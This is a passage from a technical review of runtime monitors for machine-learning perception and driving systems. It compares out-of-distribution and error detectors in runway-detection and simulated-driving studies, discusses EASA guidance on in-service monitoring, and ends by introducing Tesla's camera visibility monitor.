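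This is a good reply to the complaint that OOD detectors discard correct outputs, because a label that later proves correct may still have been unsafe to rely on at the time. It does not help with errors on ordinary inputs, which even the perfect detector missed. It also depends on the monitor recognising unusual inputs, so the findings of Li and colleagues weaken it whenever the monitor relies on a classifier's features or probabilities. A brightness check avoids that problem, but it would not detect a dog misclassified as a cat.

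Jaeger and colleagues accept that detecting outliers is a legitimate goal when there is no classification task, as in searching unlabelled data for anomalies. It is also legitimate for finding new scenes to add to a training set.

### When a new class guarantees an error

For new classes, the two goals don't seem to conflict. A classifier that knows only cats and trucks must be wrong about a frog, so detecting the frog also detects the error. Guérin and colleagues agree, and their precision of 1 for new classes reflects this. Rejecting inputs from new classes therefore loses no correct outputs, but this answers the objection about lost correct outputs only for those classes.

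It does not resolve the objection about missed errors, because the network still makes mistakes on familiar classes. It also does not address the example from Li and colleagues, in which the detector did not flag dogs as a new class. The guarantee also weakens outside classification. If a pedestrian detector was not trained on kangaroos and draws no box around one, the input is new but the output is correct. The car may still need to avoid the kangaroo, but that is a requirement for another component.

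### Error detectors and unforeseen conditions

Guérin and colleagues recommend testing monitors on errors because the goal is well defined and easy to measure with labelled data. That is true of a test set, but on the road a monitor will meet conditions that no test set contained. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), which Guérin co-wrote, examined how much this matters for choosing a threshold.

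They built 24 monitors from the same three image datasets and two network designs, and tested each against nine threats spanning new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. They chose thresholds using ordinary images, either alone or with examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine. Their first method, which maximised the F1 score, made monitors reject every test image in 116 of 864 cases, so they replaced it with two better methods.

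The monitors worked best when the developers already had examples of the particular threat, which is a problem because a monitor is meant to catch threats they did not foresee. Adding examples of the other eight threats did not make up for lacking examples of that one. When each approach used the method that suited it better, thresholds chosen on ordinary pictures alone did as well on one overall measure as thresholds chosen with the other eight threats added, and better on another.

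Detecting wrong outputs is therefore the better goal, but an error detector can still miss kinds of error that nobody anticipated. Its published results may be too optimistic if the researchers tuned it on the same kind of error they later tested. OOD detectors have the same problem, so this isn't a reason to prefer them. They do have one practical advantage, because engineers can set their false-alarm rate without labels.

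### Using both kinds of score

If each kind of score finds some problems that the other misses, a system could accept an output only when both scores are good enough. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a mixture of ordinary images and new classes, counting every accepted image of a new class as an error. For an ImageNet classifier, adding the Mahalanobis distance to MSP reduced the average risk over all levels of coverage from 9.8% to 7.7% when the new classes were very different from ImageNet's, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were similar.

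These figures show the best the combination could achieve. The method uses the test results to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so adding a second score can never make the outcome worse. The researchers also ran a more realistic trial with a CIFAR-100 classifier, MSP and ReAct. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 pictures as the unusual inputs, then tested those thresholds on handwritten digits.

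Combining MSP and ReAct gave an F1 score of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for MSP alone and 24.9 for ReAct alone. If the researchers had known about the digits when they chose the two thresholds, the combination would have reached 31.9. That 5.9-point gain would have been more than three times the 1.6 points gained by adding ReAct to MSP.

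## Runway detection: three monitors compared on one task

Adding a second score to a classifier's monitor brought only small gains in the image experiments. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues tested a broader combination of three monitors on a network that detects runways for vision-based landing. This kind of landing calculates an aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image, so the network first has to find the runway and draw a box around it. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain (ODD), another checks whether the image resembles the training images, and the third checks the network's internals for signs of a wrong output.

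### The network and its test images

The network is a small version of YOLOv5, the design that SMIRK also uses. The images come from LARD, a public set of runway pictures made with Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside the researchers' ODD, and they discarded the rest. They divided the remaining images by runway, much as SMIRK's developers had divided theirs by human figure, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation.

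The main test set has 2,212 images of 79 further runways. The researchers call it nominal, meaning nobody deliberately degraded the images, though some lie outside the ODD. They left out LARD's real footage because the network was trained only on synthetic images, so the experiment contains no real photographs.

They scored the network strictly. A predicted box counts as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 70%, instead of the usual 50%. An image counts as wrong if it has a false box or a missed runway. By this measure the network was wrong on 20.2% of the nominal images. (The paper also gives a recall of 78.1%. With one runway per image, that would make at least 21.9% of the images wrong. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to change the comparisons below.)

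### Three checks in sequence

The ODD monitor runs first. The written ODD has four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and it is clear daylight without fog or rain. The monitor checks only the cone condition. It accepts an image if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and within set limits for roll, pitch and yaw.

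In the experiment, these values come from the dataset, so they are exact. An aircraft would have to get them from satellite navigation and motion sensors. This is slightly awkward because the camera system is meant to work out the aircraft's position, but a rough independent estimate would be enough for most of the cone.

The second monitor, the OOD monitor, calculates each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and how many edges it contains. The researchers fitted a curve to each property's distribution across the training images and cut off the extreme ends, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties falls beyond its cut-off. The researchers adapted the method from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025),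 which reports flight tests from a project on air-taxi landings. In one demonstration, the aircraft aborted its landing because puppets representing people were on the landing site.

If both monitors accept the image, the network processes it and the third monitor examines the result. Dario and colleagues use box abstraction, the idea behind the Outside-the-Box monitor for image classifiers. Engineers build the monitor in four steps:

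1. They run the trained network on its training images and record, for every detection, the vector of values in the last layer before the output.
2. They keep only the vectors from correct detections.
3. They divide these vectors into groups.
4. For each group and each feature, they store the smallest and largest value. These limits form a box with as many dimensions as there are features.

In operation, the monitor accepts a detection if its vector v falls inside at least one box, meaning min_i ≤ v_i ≤ max_i for every feature i of that box.

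The grouping can make a large difference. Suppose there are two features, and the correct detections lie around (1, 1) and (5, 5). A single box around all of them would also contain (1, 5), which is far from any correct detection, while two smaller boxes would exclude it. The check is fast because it needs only two comparisons per feature for each box, and engineers can add it without retraining the network. But it examines only detections, so it may have nothing to examine when the network finds no runway in an image.

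### The results and a random baseline

With all three monitors, safety gain was 0.097, residual hazard 0.105 and availability cost 0.311. Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors rejected about half of the images the network got wrong, with a high rate of false alarms.

The monitors' results seem less impressive when compared with rejecting images at random. If r is the share of all images rejected (SG + AC) and e is the network's error rate (SG + RH), rejecting the same share at random gives an expected safety gain of r × e. The first three columns of the table are the paper's results, and the other three are calculated from them.

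| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Images rejected | SG of random rejection | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 0.070 | 19.5% |
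| ODD + box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| OOD + box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 0.055 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 0.082 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of the images, but the error rate among the rest falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting the same share at random would give a safety gain of about 0.082, so most of the monitors' combined gain of 0.097 comes from rejecting so many images.

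Of the three monitors used singly, only the box monitor clearly did better than chance. The ODD monitor rejected about 453 images and caught about 102 wrong ones, where a random choice of that many images would include about 92, give or take 8. The OOD monitor caught about 91, where chance would give 85, give or take 7. Both differences could be luck, especially as many images show the same runway, so they are not independent. The box monitor caught about 88 where chance would give 47, a difference far too large to be luck.

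The three measures penalize the ODD monitor for doing its job, which is to keep the system within its stated conditions. It should reject an image from outside the cone even if the network finds the runway. The measures count that rejection as lost availability, although the system isn't meant to work there. It is fairer to test the other two monitors only on images inside the cone, where the network's error rate is 19.6%. The network was wrong on about 19% of the images the OOD monitor rejected there, which is no better than picking at random, and on about 39% of those the box monitor rejected.

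The table also gives reason to doubt the value of using all three monitors. With the ODD and box monitors together, the error rate among accepted images is 17.6%. Adding the OOD monitor removes another 13% of all images without changing the error rate.

Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other, because combining them gives a safety gain close to the sum of their separate gains. The monitors respond to different things, but the size of the combined gain is poor evidence that they catch different kinds of error. Three independent random monitors with the same rejection rates would together achieve about 85% of the sum of their separate gains, compared with 76% for the real monitors.

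The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of undamaged images. If the cut-off was 1% at each end, the four properties together could exclude at most 8% of images that followed the fitted curves, so images of the 79 new runways probably differ in brightness, colour or texture from images of the 22 in the training data. The network performed about as well on these images as on others. Tests of image classifiers also showed that unusual inputs do not always lead to wrong outputs.

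### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded all 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths, which produced 15 altered copies of the test set. They changed the brightness and added fog, defocus blur, frosted blur (as if seen through frosted glass) and Gaussian noise (random grain). They left out the ODD monitor because degrading an image doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position.

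The OOD monitor was much more active here, and its residual hazard fell to zero in six of the 15 conditions. The selected results in the next table show how this happened.

| Condition | Network's error rate | Images rejected by OOD monitor | RH | AC | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 0.153 | 0.311 | 25.5% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 78.6% | 0.062 | 0.587 | 29.0% |
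| Strong fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 0.012 | 0.666 | 23% |
| Strong frosted blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 0.124 | 0.433 | 43.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.000 | 0.679 | Almost none accepted |
| Strong brightness | 60.5% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.395 | None accepted |
| Strong defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.384 | None accepted |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.184 | None accepted |

The residual hazard reached zero because the monitor rejected every image or, in light noise, all but about one in 500. When the monitor accepted a substantial share of images, its selection was often no better than chance. In light fog, medium fog and strong frosted blur, the accepted images had a slightly higher error rate than the whole set.

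Rejecting every image can still be the right response when noise is strong, because the network is then wrong on four images in five and a pilot is better off without it. If one image in ten had strong noise and the others were ordinary, the network would be wrong on 26.3% of all images, and the OOD monitor would lower the error rate among accepted images to 19.9%. If only one in a hundred had strong noise, the monitor would lower the rate from 20.8% to 19.9%. Almost all of the benefit comes from detecting strong noise, so it depends on how often such noise occurs.

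The box monitor showed nearly the opposite pattern. In strong noise it rejected only 13% of the images. The network was wrong on about 36% of those, compared with 82% of the whole set, so the monitor did much worse than random rejection. It also fell below chance at the other two noise levels and in strong defocus blur. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network's own processing, so anything that disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. Another possible reason is that the network found no runway in many noisy images, which would leave no detection to compare with the boxes. The researchers recommend first filtering out clearly abnormal images with an OOD monitor, then using the box monitor for finer decisions on the rest.

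### Precaution and availability

Dario and colleagues defend the OOD monitor's many needless rejections as a precaution. They add that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because such images are relatively rare in practice.

The argument for the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is stronger in fog than the paper suggests. The written operational design domain (ODD) excludes fog, but the ODD monitor could not check the weather because the dataset does not record it. The OOD monitor enforced that exclusion when it rejected foggy images, and its "availability cost" of 0.666 in strong fog represents time when the system should not have been in use anyway. A safety case could defend those rejections without evidence about the network's errors. It would still need evidence about light fog, because the monitor accepted 60% of those images, which are also outside the ODD.

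The monitor rejected correct outputs on 15% of the nominal images, which were not corrupted, so the reply does not cover those rejections. Developers also cannot assume that bad images will be rare, because frequent haze or low sun at an airport could produce them for hours at a time.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for use in safety-critical systems, and that their framework will be fully validated only once each type of monitor performs well. The remaining errors are at least as serious an obstacle, since more than one accepted image in six is wrong. For large transport aircraft, aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a wrong box in one image is far from a catastrophe and software can compare successive images. Even so, an engineer would need strong evidence from elsewhere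 in the system that these errors do not together produce a wrong position.

### What European guidance asks of a monitor

The most detailed official guidance on this subject in Europe comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In March 2024 it published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as part of a team (Level 2). It sets objectives for companies seeking approval, several of which concern monitoring in operation:

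- The system should be able to check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both their range and their distribution.
- It should be able to check that its outputs stay within specified performance limits.
- It should give a level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty, and check that this stays within a specified level.
- It should pass on the results of these checks for recording.
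- Users should have training and instructions for responding to the checks, and should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act.

The recordings also have a longer-term use. In EASA's example, a designer compares the inputs met in service with the original assumptions about the ODD to see whether the inputs have drifted far enough to affect performance.

The ODD and OOD monitors in the runway experiment correspond roughly to the first objective, which covers the range and distribution of inputs, and the box monitor is closest to the checks on output. None of these objectives sets a minimum for errors caught or a maximum for false alarms. A company could therefore build the input distribution check described in the first objective and find that it detects wrong outputs no better than chance. The company would have to set both limits itself and justify them in its safety assessment.

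*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned part, and that defining the ODD for that part remains a key difficulty. The runway experiment had the same difficulty. A third of the training images turned out to be outside the ODD, and the monitor could check only one of the ODD's four conditions.

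The concept paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives for use until formal rules exist. Those rules are still being developed. EASA's paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (2026) lists a first formal proposal from 10 November 2025, which responds to the European Union's AI Act, and a proposed third issue of the concept paper from 3 June 2026. The third issue adds advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it also extends the guidance to further techniques such as reinforcement learning. The announcement invited comments until 12 August.

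The comment period on the formal proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

### Monitoring the model's internal representation

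Another objective in EASA's 2024 guidance is that an AI system working in a team with people should build its own "situation representation". EASA uses this phrase for the machine equivalent of a pilot's situation awareness, meaning information about the surroundings, the system and the user, processed so that the system can anticipate what comes next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, May 2026) applies the phrase to the features inside a neural network and proposes a monitor for them. This considerably reinterprets EASA's objective, which is about cooperation between people and machines and does not mention a network's internal features. The proposed monitor can be judged without relying on this reinterpretation.

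The network locates the four corners of a runway. It cuts the image into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers. A final layer with about 1,500 adjustable values turns these descriptions into corner positions. The researchers kept this layer small so that the patch descriptions would have to contain almost all of the network's information about the runway.

They then broke each description z into a sum of reusable parts, which they call atoms:

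z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

All patches share the same 512 atoms d, and each patch has at most eight non-zero coefficients x. Each atom is meant to represent something a person can recognise, such as a runway edge or the colouring of a particular simulator.

The researchers sorted the atoms by how evenly they were active across four image sources, a flight simulator and three collections of satellite or aerial imagery. They call an atom contentful if it is active about equally often in all four, because it probably responds to the runway, and stylistic if it is active mainly in one, because it probably responds to that source's appearance. They measure unevenness as the standard deviation of the four activity rates divided by their mean. This is 0.07 for rates of 9%, 10%, 10% and 11%, and 1.56 for rates of 37%, 1%, 1% and 1%. They set the dividing line at the median, so half of the atoms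 are contentful by definition.

The researchers estimated that contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the final layer's reliance. They regard this as evidence that the network uses the runway itself rather than accidental features of the images. The result is suggestive, but the measure did not distinguish this network from a less accurate one that they trained from scratch. The second network scored 80%, statistically the same, although its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

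The monitor checks which atoms on its list are active in a summary of the image, adds up their positive weights, and converts the total into a probability that the network has what it needs. By default, it rejects an image with none of the listed atoms. With 34 of the 512 atoms on the list, 78% of them contentful, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.96. An engineer can also see which atoms were missing when it rejected an image, whereas a Mahalanobis distance gives only a number.

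The test was much easier than the one in the runway experiment. The monitor had to accept crops that contained the runway and reject crops from the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame, where the network could not have located them. The result shows that the monitor can distinguish images with a runway in view from those without one, after training on labelled examples of both, but not whether it can detect when the network puts the corners in the wrong place.

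Those errors matter most during an approach. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the line of approach. Their better network had a median error of 1.9 pixels and a mean of 4.4 on test images that contained the runway, so nearly half of those images were close to or beyond that limit. The researchers could rerun the monitor on the same images, count how many of the large errors it rejects, and compare the result with random rejection and with a box monitor. They also plan to study whether the atoms stay the same when the network is retrained; if not, engineers will have to rebuild the list for every new version.

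## Simulated driving: does a warning come in time?

The runway monitors checked one image at a time, and no aircraft acted on their alarms. In a moving vehicle, a correct alarm helps only if it comes early enough to respond. Researchers cannot let real cars crash to test this, so they use simulators, where they can also repeat the same drive with and without a monitor.

*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025) is a master's thesis supervised by an engineer at Volvo Cars. It uses the CARLA driving simulator only as a source of street images and does not test driving. Chen and Wang trained a small YOLOv5 network on these images and built an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. As they added noise, the distance grew and the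 network's boxes matched the real objects less well.

They then took noisy images close to their chosen threshold and removed the ones above it. The mean IoU rose from 0.0284 to 0.0354, which they report as a 24.6% improvement. But an IoU of 0.035 means the boxes barely overlapped the objects, so the detector accepted images on which the network was almost useless. They never had a simulated car respond to an alarm, so the thesis doesn't show whether an alarm would come in time.

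### From an alarm to avoided harm

Several things have to happen before an alarm prevents a crash. The monitor detects a problem, the software confirms it over several frames, the system decides how to respond, and the car carries out the manoeuvre. The car keeps moving throughout. If it travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, takes t_c seconds to confirm and t_d seconds to decide, and brakes at rate a, the first suspicious frame must come at a distance of at least

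d = v × (t_c + t_d) + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car travels 10 metres during half a second of confirmation. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33 metres, so the car needs 43 metres to stop even if the decision to brake takes no time. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.2 seconds, which is the minimum lead time between the alarm and the crash that would follow if nobody intervened. Every tenth of a second spent deciding or building up brake pressure adds 2 metres.

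| Confirmation time | Braking rate | Distance needed | Lead time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 35 m | 1.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 s |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 77 m | 3.8 s |
| 10 s | 6 m/s² | 233 m | 11.7 s |

The third row represents a slippery road. Snow and heavy rain can trigger an OOD detector. They also lengthen the braking distance, so the car needs an earlier warning.

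The ten-second confirmation in the last row comes from a proposal in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023). Sämann and Gross trained a network on synthetic street scenes at dawn, then tried to recognise other seasons, weather and times of day by how badly a second network reconstructed each image. Scores for single images overlapped, but averages over 50 images separated dawn from all the other conditions perfectly. Collecting 50 images takes ten seconds at five images a second, which is fast enough to notice nightfall but too slow to warn of an obstacle. They expect a higher frame rate to shorten the wait, although consecutive frames would be more alike, so each would add less information.

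### Predicting that a car will leave the road

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019), an influential early experiment, tested whether a monitor could predict a failure several seconds ahead. The researchers had three published steering networks drive around three simulated tracks at up to 30 miles per hour, and added darkness, rain, snow and fog that grew stronger and weaker in one-minute cycles. Their monitor, SelfOracle, used an autoencoder to reconstruct the camera image, as SMIRK's does, but averaged the reconstruction error over several frames because they reasoned that a single odd frame has little effect on the driving.

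A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a steering error points it 2 degrees away from the direction of its lane. If the next frame, a twentieth of a second later, corrects the error, the car drifts about 3.5 centimetres. If the error lasts two seconds, the car drifts 1.4 metres and may leave its lane.

An alarm counted as successful only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With one of its two best autoencoders, SelfOracle predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%). It also raised a false alarm in 5% of the normal three-second periods in ordinary conditions and 12% of those in the altered conditions, where there were about five false alarms for every two correct ones. A stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate in ordinary conditions to 0.2%, but SelfOracle then predicted only 56% of the failures.

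Four seconds would be plenty of time to stop, but part of this lead time comes from the design of the test. Stocco and colleagues were surprised that the predictions hardly got worse when warnings had to come six seconds ahead. They attribute this to the tracks having unusual conditions nearly all the time. A monitor that reacts to fog will warn early of any crash in fog, but it will also warn when the car gets through safely. The researchers scored recorded images and left the car's response to a warning for future work.

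Two members of the group later tried a different signal. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained several copies of a steering network from different random starting points, called a deep ensemble, and treated disagreement between the copies as a warning. They tested the ensemble on more than 250 failures caused by bad conditions or by faults deliberately introduced into the network. It predicted most of them several seconds ahead with no false alarms. It also did better than SelfOracle, so, as with image classifiers, the network's uncertainty predicted failures better than the strangeness of the image did. But the cars only had to stay on a track, which is much simpler than driving among other vehicles.

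### Warnings before a collision

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested monitors in simulated traffic. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Other cars cut in or braked suddenly on a highway, and turned or drove across Apollo's path at a junction. The researchers varied the positions, speeds and timing of the other cars, but did not add fog or sensor faults.

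Their monitor reads the messages that pass between Apollo's modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. They trained it on simulated crashes, so it is a collision predictor, not an OOD detector. For comparison, they gave the same messages to a SelfOracle-style OOD detector, an autoencoder trained only on driving without collisions.

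The collision predictor's median lead time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the junction, both longer than the 2.2 seconds calculated above. At the junction, a simple rule based on the time to collision warned only 1.1 seconds ahead. After half a second to confirm the warning, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would have 12 metres left to brake and would hit a stationary obstacle at 16 metres per second.

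The next table shows how many runs had an alarm, calculated from the paper's precision and recall. The researchers set the thresholds to flag about 5% of safe frames, or 1% in the last row. Apollo's messages arrive 20 times a second.

| Monitor | Highway collisions with an alarm (of 25) | Safe highway runs with an alarm (of 50) | Junction collisions with an alarm (of 99) | Safe junction runs with an alarm (of 33) |
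|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, one frame | 24 | 50 | 82 | 32 |
| Autoencoder, three frames in a row | 18 | 43 | 63 | 17 |
| Collision predictor, one frame | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |
| Collision predictor, three frames in a row | 25 | 39 | 91 | 18 |
| Collision predictor, three frames, stricter threshold | 16 | 19 | 55 | 2 |

When one flagged frame was enough to raise an alarm, the autoencoder raised one before 24 of the 25 highway collisions, but also in all 50 safe runs. An alarm therefore gave no reason to expect a crash. The collision predictor did better but still raised an alarm in 42 safe highway runs. A detector that flags 5% of safe frames will flag at least one frame in most runs, because an average highway run lasts about 22 seconds and contains over 400 frames.

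The same problem casts doubt on the 4.2-second lead time. The researchers trained the monitor to recognise collisions up to three seconds away, but more than half of its highway warnings came earlier than that. Some of these were probably false alarms in runs that happened to end in a crash. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about another rule-based monitor, which "detected" three highway collisions even though every frame it flagged was safe.

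Requiring three frames in a row takes only a tenth of a second and helped a little. Combined with the stricter threshold, it reduced the false alarms at the junction to two runs, but the monitor then missed 44 of the 99 collisions. The researchers did not connect any of these alarms to the brakes.

### When an alarm applies the brakes

Guerin and colleagues let alarms stop a simulated car, which prevented half of its accidents but lost 80% of the driving. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a newer and larger experiment in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They monitored UniAD, a neural network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds from camera images. The simulator, NeuroNCAP, creates its images from recordings of real streets and adds another road user that stands in the way, approaches head-on or comes from the side.

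The researchers trained two versions of their monitor to predict whether a planned path would lead to a collision. One uses UniAD's internal features, and the other also uses UniAD's predictions of where other road users will be relative to the planned path. They compared both with a simple rule that raises an alarm when UniAD's predictions put another road user too close to the path. After an alarm, the car brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared and stays stopped. They tested each version in 1,000 runs, and the learned monitors' training data did not include the test scenes.

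| What triggers the brakes | Stationary obstacle | Head-on | From the side | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (UniAD alone) | 36.6% | 85.2% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| Simple rule | 1.4% | 81.6% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| Monitor reading features | 6.0% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 26.5% |
| Monitor reading features and positions | 0.6% | 55.6% | 14.8% | 23.7% |

The better monitor prevented 63% of the collisions. The simple rule prevented about three quarters as many, so most of the benefit did not require a learned monitor. The timing of the braking mattered. NeuroNCAP's baseline car brakes the same way, but only after it detects something in a corridor directly ahead, and it crashed in every head-on and side run.

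Head-on encounters remained dangerous with every monitor. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the monitored car takes 3.8 seconds to stop, including half a second to confirm the alarm. In that time it covers 43 metres and the other car covers 77, so they must be at least 120 metres apart at the first alarm for the monitored car to stop before they collide. Even then, the stopped car is still in the other car's path, so it would need a fallback that includes steering.

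The usual scores would not have predicted how the monitors ranked at preventing collisions. In the simulator, the simple rule had a slightly higher AUROC than the monitor that reads only features (0.80 against 0.78, a difference that could be chance), yet nearly twice as many head-on collisions still happened with the rule. Disagreement between copies of a network had worked well for staying on a track, but it worked poorly in traffic. On recordings of real driving, disagreement about where the car should end up had an AUROC of only 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for another planner.

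The monitors also depend on what the planner detects. In the recordings, between 11% and 21% of the dangerous plans involved an object that the planner had not detected. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the better monitor caught 79% of UniAD's dangerous plans when UniAD had detected the object, but only 17.5% when it had not. SMIRK's safety cage has a similar weakness.

This is good evidence that an alarm can prevent simulated crashes, but it concerns collision predictors, so it does not show that an OOD detector would do the same. The experiment also has no comparison with a car that brakes at random or in every run. Most runs without a monitor ended in a crash, so braking would often have helped even if the alarms had been poorly chosen.

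For the same reason, NeuroNCAP could not measure the harm from unnecessary braking. Xiong and colleagues therefore counted false alarms on 50 minutes of recorded real driving. They treated a plan as dangerous if it would have brought the car within a metre of another road user. With one false alarm every two minutes, the better monitor caught between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. Even one every two minutes would give a taxi 240 false alarms in an eight-hour day. The researchers say 50 minutes is far too short to measure a rate suitable for use on roads, such as one false alarm an hour.

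Some of the "dangerous" plans might have been harmless, because a planner replaces its plan many times before the car could follow any one plan for three seconds. The four planners produced a new dangerous episode every 26 to 45 seconds. A monitor that stopped the car for each episode would often react to a mistake that the next plan would have corrected.

### When stopping is the hazard

Braking after a false alarm can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Another car follows one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first after about three seconds, going 9 metres per second (32 km/h) faster. Even if there is no car behind, the stopped car can block a lane or a junction.

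Gentler braking reduces this risk but requires an earlier warning. At 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind would have ample room, but the first car would need 110 metres and a lead time of 5.5 seconds to stop for a real obstacle. Xiong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, matching the braking to the monitor's confidence, so that a low-confidence alarm slows the car only slightly.

Other experiments show that a fallback also needs testing in normal operation. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulated runs with no injected faults. The monitor triggered fallbacks at all five settings for how far it looked ahead, and at four of them some runs failed to complete their mission. Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate may do more harm than good, as one with a rate of 2.3% did in robot tasks described in *RESCUE* (2026).

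### From the simulator to the road

Simulated tests contain far more danger than ordinary driving, which makes alarms look more reliable. For UniAD, the better of Xiong and colleagues' monitors had a similar AUROC in the simulator (0.87) and on real recordings (0.90). But when it was set to catch half of the dangerous plans, 95% of its alarms were correct in the simulator and only 63% on the recordings. The main reason is probably that half of the simulated samples were dangerous, compared with 8% of the recorded ones. Actual collisions are much rarer than dangerous plans, so most alarms on the road could be false even if the monitor distinguished danger from safety as well as it did in these tests.

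Simulated images also differ from real ones. Chen and Wang note that CARLA has a limited range of vehicles, reproduces weather, light and seasons imperfectly, and produces sensor data that may not match data from real sensors. Cheng and colleagues reduced one source of error by having Apollo interpret the simulated sensor data itself, whereas some earlier studies supplied the true positions of other vehicles. Apollo could then make perception errors, though not necessarily the ones it would make on a real road.

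This difference is a particular problem for an OOD detector. One trained on real photographs may flag every simulated scene as unusual, and one trained on simulated images may react quite differently to real snow than to simulated snow. Engineers can check part of this by repeating some of the simulated drives on a test track, with dummies as obstacles, and comparing when the alarms come and how far the car travels before it stops. Results can change even between simulators, as SMIRK's developers found in earlier work.

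Simulation remains useful for finding known kinds of failure with few resources. Cheng and colleagues used their monitor's mistakes to choose six more hours of simulated driving, then retrained the monitor. The share of dangerous junction frames it caught rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 70% after six hours of randomly chosen runs. But all the new runs used the same junction and varied only ten settings for the other cars' speeds and starting times, so they could not include a hazard that nobody had programmed.

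## Tesla's visibility monitor: evidence from the road

Public roads contain hazards that nobody programmed into a simulator, and millions of cars already drive on them with a visibility monitor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It then added what the US regulator calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

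Tesla's monitor checks whether poor visibility is degrading the input to FSD, a supervised driver-assistance system. It does not check whether FSD has misread the scene. The main fallback is the driver, so a warning helps only if the driver has time to take over.

How the monitor works is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), filed in December 2024, Tesla asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, to keep the company's technical answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles. NHTSA later received another answer that has no public version, according to its *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

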